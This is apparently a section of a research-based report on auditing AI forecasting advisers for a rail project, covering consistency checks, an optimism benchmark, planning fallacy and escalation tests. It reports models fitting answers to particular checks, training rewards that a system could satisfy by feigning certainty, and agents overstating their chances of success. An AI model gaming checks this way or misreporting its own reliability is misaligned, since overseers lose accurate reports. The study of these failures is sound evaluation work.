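Paleka and colleagues tested 15 forecasters built from 2024 models, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. They used 242 questions from forecasting sites and 1,000 written from news articles, all of which resolved between May and August 2024. From questions like these they built 500 examples of each check, but ran only 50 of each on o1-preview because of its cost. They compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score. In the table, a positive correlation means the more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

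| Check (arbitrage measure) | Forecasting sites | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chain of two conditions | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Both events happen | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Either event happens | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The paper describes some checks as having correlations above 0.9, but only one of its 40 figures for individual checks is that high, and the highest of 40 is probably partly due to chance. The researchers also left out forecasters that did worse than always answering 50%, so at most 14 remained. With 14 independent forecasters, the true correlation behind the combined figure of 0.62 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. The actual uncertainty is larger because several of the forecasters were the same model with different instructions.

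Better models may also simply be better at both tasks. Scores on the MMLU exam questions had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with accuracy on the two sets, not much lower than those for the combined consistency measure. A second consistency measure, which allows for random error in the forecasts, had higher correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

One plausible reason the conditional checks did better is that they catch a forecaster that answers 50% to everything. Such a forecaster passes the negation check perfectly, though its answers carry no information about the events. It fails the conditional check. If one event has a 50% chance, and a second has a 50% chance given the first, the chance of both is 25%, but the forecaster answers 50%, a contradiction that scores 0.069.

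Newer models also contradict themselves. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, on the chances that a share's return the next day would fall in various ranges. They measured the sure profit per pound staked, which ranged from 0.2p for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 20p for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. (Some of the models may have known the share prices from their training data, which would have affected the accuracy ranking.)

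Consistency also separated 101 of the 105 pairs of models, while Brier scores separated only 32. An auditor choosing between two advisers could therefore find a difference in consistency with far fewer questions than a difference in Brier scores, although the more consistent adviser might not be more accurate.

### Three thousand checks for 2028

All the evidence linking consistency to accuracy comes from short-term questions. To check consistency over longer periods, Paleka and colleagues wrote 900 questions that resolve by 2028, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union. They turned these into 3,000 checks, 300 of each kind. GPT-4o failed 49% of the negation checks, 66% of the conditional checks and 7% of the consequence checks.

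A model can't have memorised the answers to questions about 2028, because they don't exist yet. Once the outcomes are known, researchers will be able to test whether consistency in 2024 and 2025 predicted accuracy three or four years later. That test would be much closer to a ministry's problem than the results from summer 2024.

Chandak and colleagues ran the 3,000 checks on Qwen3-8B before and after training it on the outcomes of news events. The average sure profit fell on nine of the ten kinds of check, including by 67% on consequence and 15% on conditional checks, but rose by 46% on negation, from 0.043 to 0.063. Overall, inconsistency fell by 15% on the arbitrage measure and 4% on the other measure. The improvements given in the paper's main text, 44% and 19%, don't match its table.

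Even the smaller improvement is useful evidence, because the training rewarded accuracy, not consistency. But one model got worse at the simplest check as its forecasting improved, which is a reason not to rely on any single check.

Andrews and Sarkar also asked GPT-OSS-120B about a share's return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead. The sure profit was 0.8p, 0.7p and 0.8p per pound respectively, compared with 0.2p for the next day. Contradictions were therefore more common in long-range forecasts, but no more common at ten years than at two. The long-range questions also had more complicated wording, which may explain some of the increase.

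### Making the forecasts agree

If consistent forecasters tend to be accurate, making a forecaster consistent might make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini. For each question, a program wrote a related question, asked the model both, and corrected the forecast as the bettor would. The program could repeat the correction up to four times.

After four rounds of correction for negation, failures on the negation check fell from 43% to 9%. But the average violation on the conditional check rose from 0.062 to 0.131, and the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201. Paleka and colleagues concluded that the gains did not reliably carry over to other checks or to accuracy.

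One version, using a check that compares the chance of an event with its chances if some other event does or doesn't happen, did better than this conclusion suggests. After four corrections, average violations had fallen on all ten checks, and the Brier score had improved to 0.173. The improvement may have come mostly from averaging rather than from logic, since each correction also adds more answers from the model, and averaging several answers often improves a forecast.

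An example adapted from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) shows that making forecasts consistent does not always improve each of them. Suppose the system gives the rail link a 50% chance of opening by the end of 2035 and a 40% chance of opening by the end of 2036. The smallest correction that makes these consistent sets both to 45%. If the true chances are 40% for 2035 and 50% for 2036, both forecasts improve. If they are 30% for 2035 and 40% for 2036, the 2036 forecast goes from exactly right to five points too high.

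The total squared error still falls in the second case, from 0.04 to 0.025. The smallest correction of this kind can never increase the total squared distance from the true probabilities, but it may improve only the forecast for a question that nobody needed answered.

Yuan and colleagues had more success by using the reasoning behind each forecast. They gave a small model a group of related questions, along with a GPT-5.1 forecaster's probabilities and explanations. They trained it to be accurate on the questions with known outcomes, to avoid contradictions, and to stay close to the original forecasts. On 1,587 new questions from ForecastBench, the method reduced contradictions by 82% to 90%, depending on the kind.

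| Method | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Trained model with the explanations | −9.3% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% |
| Smallest correction that removes contradictions | −2.8% |
| Trained model without the explanations | −2.7% |

Here too, consistency alone did little to improve accuracy. Most of the gain depended on the explanations, presumably because they helped the model work out which forecast to change. When two forecasts for the rail link conflict, officials should compare the reasoning behind them before averaging them.

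### An adviser that is consistently wrong

Suppose the rail link is equally likely to cost £1.0, £1.2, £1.4, £1.6 or £2.0 billion, and that the adviser's figure for each possibility is 40% too low.

| Cost no higher than | True chance | Adviser's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| £0.8 billion | 0% | 40% |
| £1.0 billion | 20% | 80% |
| £1.2 billion | 40% | 100% |

The adviser is badly wrong about every limit, but its forecasts pass all ten checks. It gives higher limits a higher chance of being met, as it should, and its 20% chance of exceeding £1 billion fits its 80% chance of staying within it. Adding questions about the opening date wouldn't expose the error if the adviser worked out every answer from the same set of possible costs. Comparing the sum of the parts with the total wouldn't either, because cost estimates for tunnels, track and stations that are each 40% too low still add up to the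 adviser's total.

No set of bets against this adviser guarantees a profit. Someone with records of past railways could win money from it on average, but could not be certain of winning on any one project.

Officials could catch some optimism with a check that isn't among the ten. They would ask the system for the expected number of budget overruns among the ministry's 50 current projects, then for the probability that each project will exceed its budget. The expected number has to equal the sum of the 50 probabilities. If the system forecasts 40 overruns but gives each project a 30% chance, its separate forecasts imply only 15. The curriculum expert made the same mistake by knowing how similar projects had gone and ignoring it. A system whose forecast for the whole group is equally optimistic would still pass, so officials also need a score that records the direction of its errors.

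### Training on the checks

Developers have a reason to train on consistency because they can measure it immediately, without knowing any outcomes. Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality* that other researchers have already proposed consistency rewards for training forecasters. Andrews and Sarkar suggest using their own measure in the same way.

A system trained only on such rewards could do very well by being certain of one scenario. If it always assumes that the rail link will open on 1 March 2036 and cost exactly £1 billion, every answer is 0% or 100% and none of them conflict. Yuan and colleagues' training discourages this by also rewarding accuracy, but a developer can't do that yet for questions about 2036.

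A system can also fit its answers to a particular check. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together, serious negation failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but serious disagreements between rewordings of a question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. In Andrews and Sarkar's tests, contradictions almost disappeared when GPT-OSS-120B was given all 14 questions about a share at once. An auditor should therefore ask related questions in separate sessions. If one memo contains all the probabilities for the rail link, they may be consistent only because the system had access to them all as it wrote.

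Andrews and Sarkar also found that irrelevant remarks made the same model less consistent. Two of the most harmful were a statement that the user felt really optimistic and a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. An auditor could add a promoter's enthusiastic remarks to some of the questions about the rail link and check whether the answers still agree with the answers to the other questions.

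Paleka and colleagues suggest keeping part of a benchmark secret and having a second AI system look for checks that the forecaster is likely to fail. Auditors can also exclude whole types of check from training, and score the adviser on ordinary questions that resolve within months. If the adviser improves on the checks used in training but not on the withheld checks or in its short-term Brier score, it has probably learned to pass the checks rather than to forecast.

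## Measuring optimism in language models without waiting for outcomes

Consistency checks can show that a system's forecasts conflict, but not whether they are too hopeful. *OptimismBench* tries to get the direction of the error from one of the simplest checks. The researchers gave 16 models 60 short scenarios with no known answer, ten of them about public policy, such as converting a bus route to rail. They asked for the chance of a good outcome and, separately, for the chance of the matching bad one. If $S$ and $F$ are the two answers in percent, the score, called Skew, is

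$$\text{Skew}=S-(100-F)$$

In one scenario, a student has attended most classes but is unsure of some topics. GPT-5.4 gave a 72% chance of passing in one answer and a 20% chance of failing in another, which implies an 80% chance of passing. Its Skew was therefore 72 − 80 = −8, which the benchmark counts as pessimistic. Over all 60 scenarios, the model's average Skew was +10.0, which counts as optimistic.

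Fourteen of the 16 models had a positive average, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had negative averages.

### A plus sign doesn't mean optimism

The formula is equivalent to $S+F-100$, which treats success and failure alike. A model that adds ten points to the chance of anything it is asked about gets a Skew of +20, even though it exaggerates risks as much as opportunities. The paper's opening example, a start-up with a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, has a Skew of −15, even though most people would call that forecast optimistic.

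The paper also gives average answers for six models, from a smaller set of runs. The last column below is the average of $S$ and $100-F$, a fairer summary of each model's estimate of the chance of success.

| Model | Chance of success | Chance of failure | Skew | Success, both answers combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57% | 56% | +13.1 | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54% | 56% | +9.7 | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 56% | +6.1 | 47% |
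| Gemini Flash 3 | 54% | 51% | +5.0 | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48% | 56% | +3.8 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43% | 49% | −7.7 | 47% |

Haiku's positive Skew comes entirely from the high probability it assigns to failure, which would normally suggest pessimism. Gemini Pro 3.1 counts as optimistic and Sonnet as pessimistic, even though Gemini assigns success a slightly lower probability than Sonnet does. So the finding that 14 of 16 models are optimistic means only that their probabilities for success and failure add up to more than 100%.

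Like the other consistency checks, Skew can't measure error against reality. Suppose only 20% of comparable railways stay within budget. An adviser that gives the rail link an 80% chance of staying within budget and a 20% chance of exceeding it is far too hopeful, but its Skew is zero. An adviser that answers 25% and 85% to the same questions is off by only five points each time, but its Skew is +10. The paper accurately describes Skew as a measure of internal coherence, though its labels suggest that Skew measures more than that.

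The same problem affects a small extra test in which seven models separately rated how strongly they would recommend acting and not acting. Six had a negative Skew, which the paper interprets as caution. But Llama 3.3-70B's Skew of −69.6 means its two ratings added up to only about 30 out of 100. Advising against both building the railway and not building it isn't cautious, because the ministry has to do one or the other.

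### Post-training and warnings

Skew is still useful for detecting changes in a model's behaviour. The researchers compared 11 models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers people want. Skew fell by 5.6 to 16.2 points in all five of Alibaba's Qwen models and rose by 15.2 to 40.9 points in all four of Meta's Llama models.

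Post-training moved some models towards consistency and others away from it. Qwen3-14B went from +16.1 to −0.1, but the smallest Qwen3 model went from −12.4 to −21.4. Llama-3.1-70B went from a nearly consistent −3.1 to +12.2, although only about 60% of its answers before post-training were usable. The researchers suspect, but haven't tested, that the developers rewarded different things. Because post-training combines several methods, the comparison also can't isolate the effect of training on approval, which made the shopping chatbots too positive. A ministry should therefore repeat its tests whenever the supplier updates the model.

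Warning GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic and asking it to correct for this had a limited effect. Its average estimate fell by 3.6 points, which the paper describes as about a third of its 10-point Skew. That comparison is loose. If both answers had fallen by 3.6 points, Skew would have fallen by 7.2. If its estimated chance of success had fallen and its estimated chance of failure had risen by the same amount, Skew wouldn't have changed, even though the model would have become less optimistic.

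Changing the answer format isn't a reliable remedy either. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) compared asking for several estimates with and without a weight for each. Asking for the weights increased three kinds of error by 2 to 4 percentage points.

### When the question contains the base rate

The skew disappeared on 15 control questions whose wording determined the answer. For example, when told that a university admits 25% of applicants, the models gave an applicant a 25% chance of admission and a 75% chance of rejection.

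This bears on the outside view, because a base rate summarizes how similar cases turned out. Unlike Kahneman's curriculum expert, the models used the base rate they had. Officials should therefore include the record of similar railways in the question instead of relying on the system to recall it. For the rail link, they could include the British overrun figures.

The control questions were very easy, though, because the text stated the answer and gave no reason to doubt it. A business case for a railway can contain hundreds of pages of reasons why it will turn out differently from earlier ones. In scenarios without a base rate, a single favourable sentence raised estimates by 13 to 15 points in two models, and an unfavourable one lowered them by 7 to 10. The larger response to favourable sentences could be a sign of optimism, or those sentences may just have been stronger.

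*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a test that is closer to a real appraisal. A model estimates how much time a project needs, then revises its estimate after being told how late similar projects ran. If the estimate barely changes, the model has shown the planning fallacy. Because the test doesn't use actual completion times, it can show that a model neglects past delays, but not that its estimate is too short.

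In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) used this test on eight older models, including GPT-4o, to see whether a user's message before the question affected the results. They tested nine biases, using messages that expressed each one. Only the planning fallacy increased in all eight models after such messages.

The messages didn't have to be optimistic about the plan. Messages expressing other biases also increased the planning fallacy, and even a neutral message usually did. One of the paper's analyses finds an additional effect from messages that expressed the planning fallacy itself, in seven of the eight models. (The study scores the size of a bias and ignores its direction, so a model that overreacted to past delays would also count as more biased.)

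An official who discusses the rail link with the system before asking for a forecast may therefore get a different forecast from one who asks straight away. Asking the same question in a fresh session, with the record of past railways included, would show how much the conversation changed the forecast.

### Forecasts with a known answer

A language model uses tokens as it works on a task, so researchers can compare its forecast of its token use with the actual total within minutes. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with five models on four kinds of task: solving box-pushing puzzles, answering questions by searching, fixing software and managing a simulated warehouse. In the warehouse task, the models also had to forecast how much money, time and storage space they would use.

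The researchers first recorded a model's complete attempt at a task without a budget limit. They then showed the same model the record up to each step and asked it to either give a range for the remaining cost or say that the task had become impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the ranges were more often too low than too high. In the best combination, only 50.2% of the ranges contained the true figure.

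The models were also slow to predict failure. On attempts that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their forecasts changed sharply only in the last fifth. Even so, stopping each attempt the first time the model rated the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failed attempts, while reducing the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

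Lin and colleagues also compared the warehouse forecasts with a rule that assumes spending will continue at its average rate so far. Hong Kong's published figures include no such comparison. The models usually predicted storage space better than the rule did, but the rule often predicted spending about as well as the models.

Training improved a small model from 25.5% to about 90% on the simpler judgement of whether a puzzle was still solvable, but its ranges contained the true cost only 47% of the time. Trained models kept only 17% to 36% of their score when the researchers moved them to a different kind of task. A developer who trains an adviser to forecast small building projects shouldn't assume that the skill will carry over to railways.

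Models' forecasts of how long they will take on a task have mostly been pessimistic. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked newer models how long they would take on 222 tasks, then timed them. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were too long on 83% of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's on 66% and Claude Fable 5.1's on 63%. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, found that GPT-5 typically overestimated its time sixfold, while two small open models tended to underestimate theirs. One plausible explanation is that the larger models base their forecasts partly on how long the work takes people.

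Sol overestimated by a fairly steady factor of about three, so dividing its forecasts by three would remove most of the average error. This correction is the reverse of an uplift and is calculated from the model's own record. The two studies used different models, so the difference between tokens and minutes may not be the only reason the bias changed direction. Either way, language models have no general planning fallacy that an auditor could correct with one number, so the auditor has to measure the bias on the quantity the adviser will forecast, such as the cost of completed railways.

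Models have greatly overestimated the chance that their work succeeds. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks and then review the finished code.

| Model | Average forecast of success | Actual success | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | +38 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | +55 |
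| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | +34 |

The last column is a true measure of optimism, because it subtracts what happened from what the model forecast. A model could have a Skew of zero and still be 55 points too optimistic. This measure needs outcomes, but an auditor can get them from tasks that finish the same day or from old projects the model hasn't memorised.

### Throwing good money after bad

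An adviser that underestimates the remaining cost of a failing project will tend to recommend continuing it. People also keep investing in failing projects because they have already invested a lot, a pattern psychologists call escalation of commitment. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, tested OpenAI's o4-mini for this pattern in 6,500 trials.

One test of language models adapts a classic experiment. An executive puts $10 million into one of a company's two divisions. Five years later, the executive learns how that division has done and divides another $20 million between the two. In the original experiment, people gave a division the most money when it was failing and they had chosen it themselves.

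| Situation, after the first choice did badly | Result |
|---|---|
| Model alone, had made the first choice | 23% of the new money to the failing division |
| Model alone, had inherited the first choice | 26% of the new money |
| Model advising an executive who wants to reinvest | Backed reinvestment in 0 of 500 trials |
| Two models deciding as equals | Escalated in 249 of 251 trials (99.2%) |
| One model deciding, another assisting | Escalated in 115 of 249 trials (46.2%) |
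| Model playing an executive with a personal stake | 69% of $50 million to the failing division |

The model behaved better than people do when it decided alone, but its record as an adviser is harder to interpret. When the executive proposed moving the money to the other division after losses, the model agreed only 12.6% of the time, so it seems to have rejected most plans, whether to move the money or to reinvest it. After good results, it reportedly backed reinvesting in the successful division 5.6% of the time and moving the money away from it 85.8% of the time. The paper describes the same numbers both as support for the executive's plan and as support for escalation, which may explain the odd pattern. Either way, the numbers are weak evidence of good judgement.

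The result for pairs is the most striking, but the published figures are inconsistent. The paper gives the average share of money going to one division as 0.992 for equals and 0.462 for the hierarchy, exactly matching the two escalation rates. These would average about 0.73 together, but the reported overall average is 0.487. The researchers also measured escalation as a yes or no in pairs and as an amount of money in single models, so the two can't be compared directly. The difference between equals and a hierarchy is probably too large for these problems to explain, but the exact rates are doubtful.

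In the last row, the executive had championed the failing division for over twenty years, held stock options tied to it, was going through a divorce and had a child's tuition to pay. A model told to play such a character may simply be playing it well. Still, a ministry has no reason to ask a model reviewing a railway to play a project director whose career depends on it.

The large number of trials makes the results precise for one model and a few prompts, but they are weak evidence about other models. Two later studies support the result for models acting alone. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found no effect of past spending on gpt-oss-120B, whatever role or setting the researchers gave it. In all 2,000 trials of *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a model called Jev declined to invest, although past spending raised the probability it gave to investing by about 5 to 9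 points. A shift of that size could change the answer in a closer case. Neither result shows what current models would do in pairs, so the 99.2% is a reason to test a panel before using it, not an estimate of how often it will fail.

### A panel reviewing the rail link midway

Suppose that by 2031 the ministry has spent £0.8 billion on the rail link and asks a panel of AI advisers whether to finish it. Completing it will cost another £0.7 billion and bring £1.3 billion of benefits. The whole project will lose £0.2 billion, but finishing is still right, because the remaining benefits exceed the remaining cost by £0.6 billion. If completion would instead cost £1.5 billion, the ministry should stop. The £0.8 billion is gone in both cases. (This ignores the cost of cancelling contracts and the value of anything the ministry could sell.)

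A recommendation to continue therefore doesn't by itself show escalation. The ministry can test for escalation by giving the panel the same remaining costs and benefits several times, changing only the amount already spent. If the panel recommends stopping after £0.2 billion but continuing after £0.8 billion, past spending is affecting its advice. The test takes an afternoon, and nobody needs to know how the railway will turn out to run it.

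As with second cost estimates, each adviser should record its recommendation before it sees the others'. If three of five advisers recommend stopping, but all five recommend continuing after a discussion that produced no new facts, the ministry should distrust the second result. Putting one adviser in charge is not enough of a safeguard, since nearly half of the hierarchical pairs also escalated.

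Agreement between advisers is weak evidence even when they work separately. Before any work began, Kaddour and colleagues' three models agreed on the likely result of 87% of the programming tasks, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were right. When told to look for faults in the finished code, the models agreed on 44% of tasks and were right about 38% of those. Assigning an adviser to argue against the railway may therefore help, though the instruction to look for faults merely lowered all of GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by about the same amount. Correcting the model's probabilities based on its past errors made them more accurate than the instruction did.

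The ministry also can't rely on an adviser's confidence to fall when the project is going badly. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell during 97% of the tasks, but by about as much on those that succeeded as on those that failed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that earlier Claude models instead became more overconfident as they worked. It would be safer for the ministry to decide in 2026 how high the remaining cost would have to be for it to stop, and to have someone other than the panel estimate that cost in 2031.
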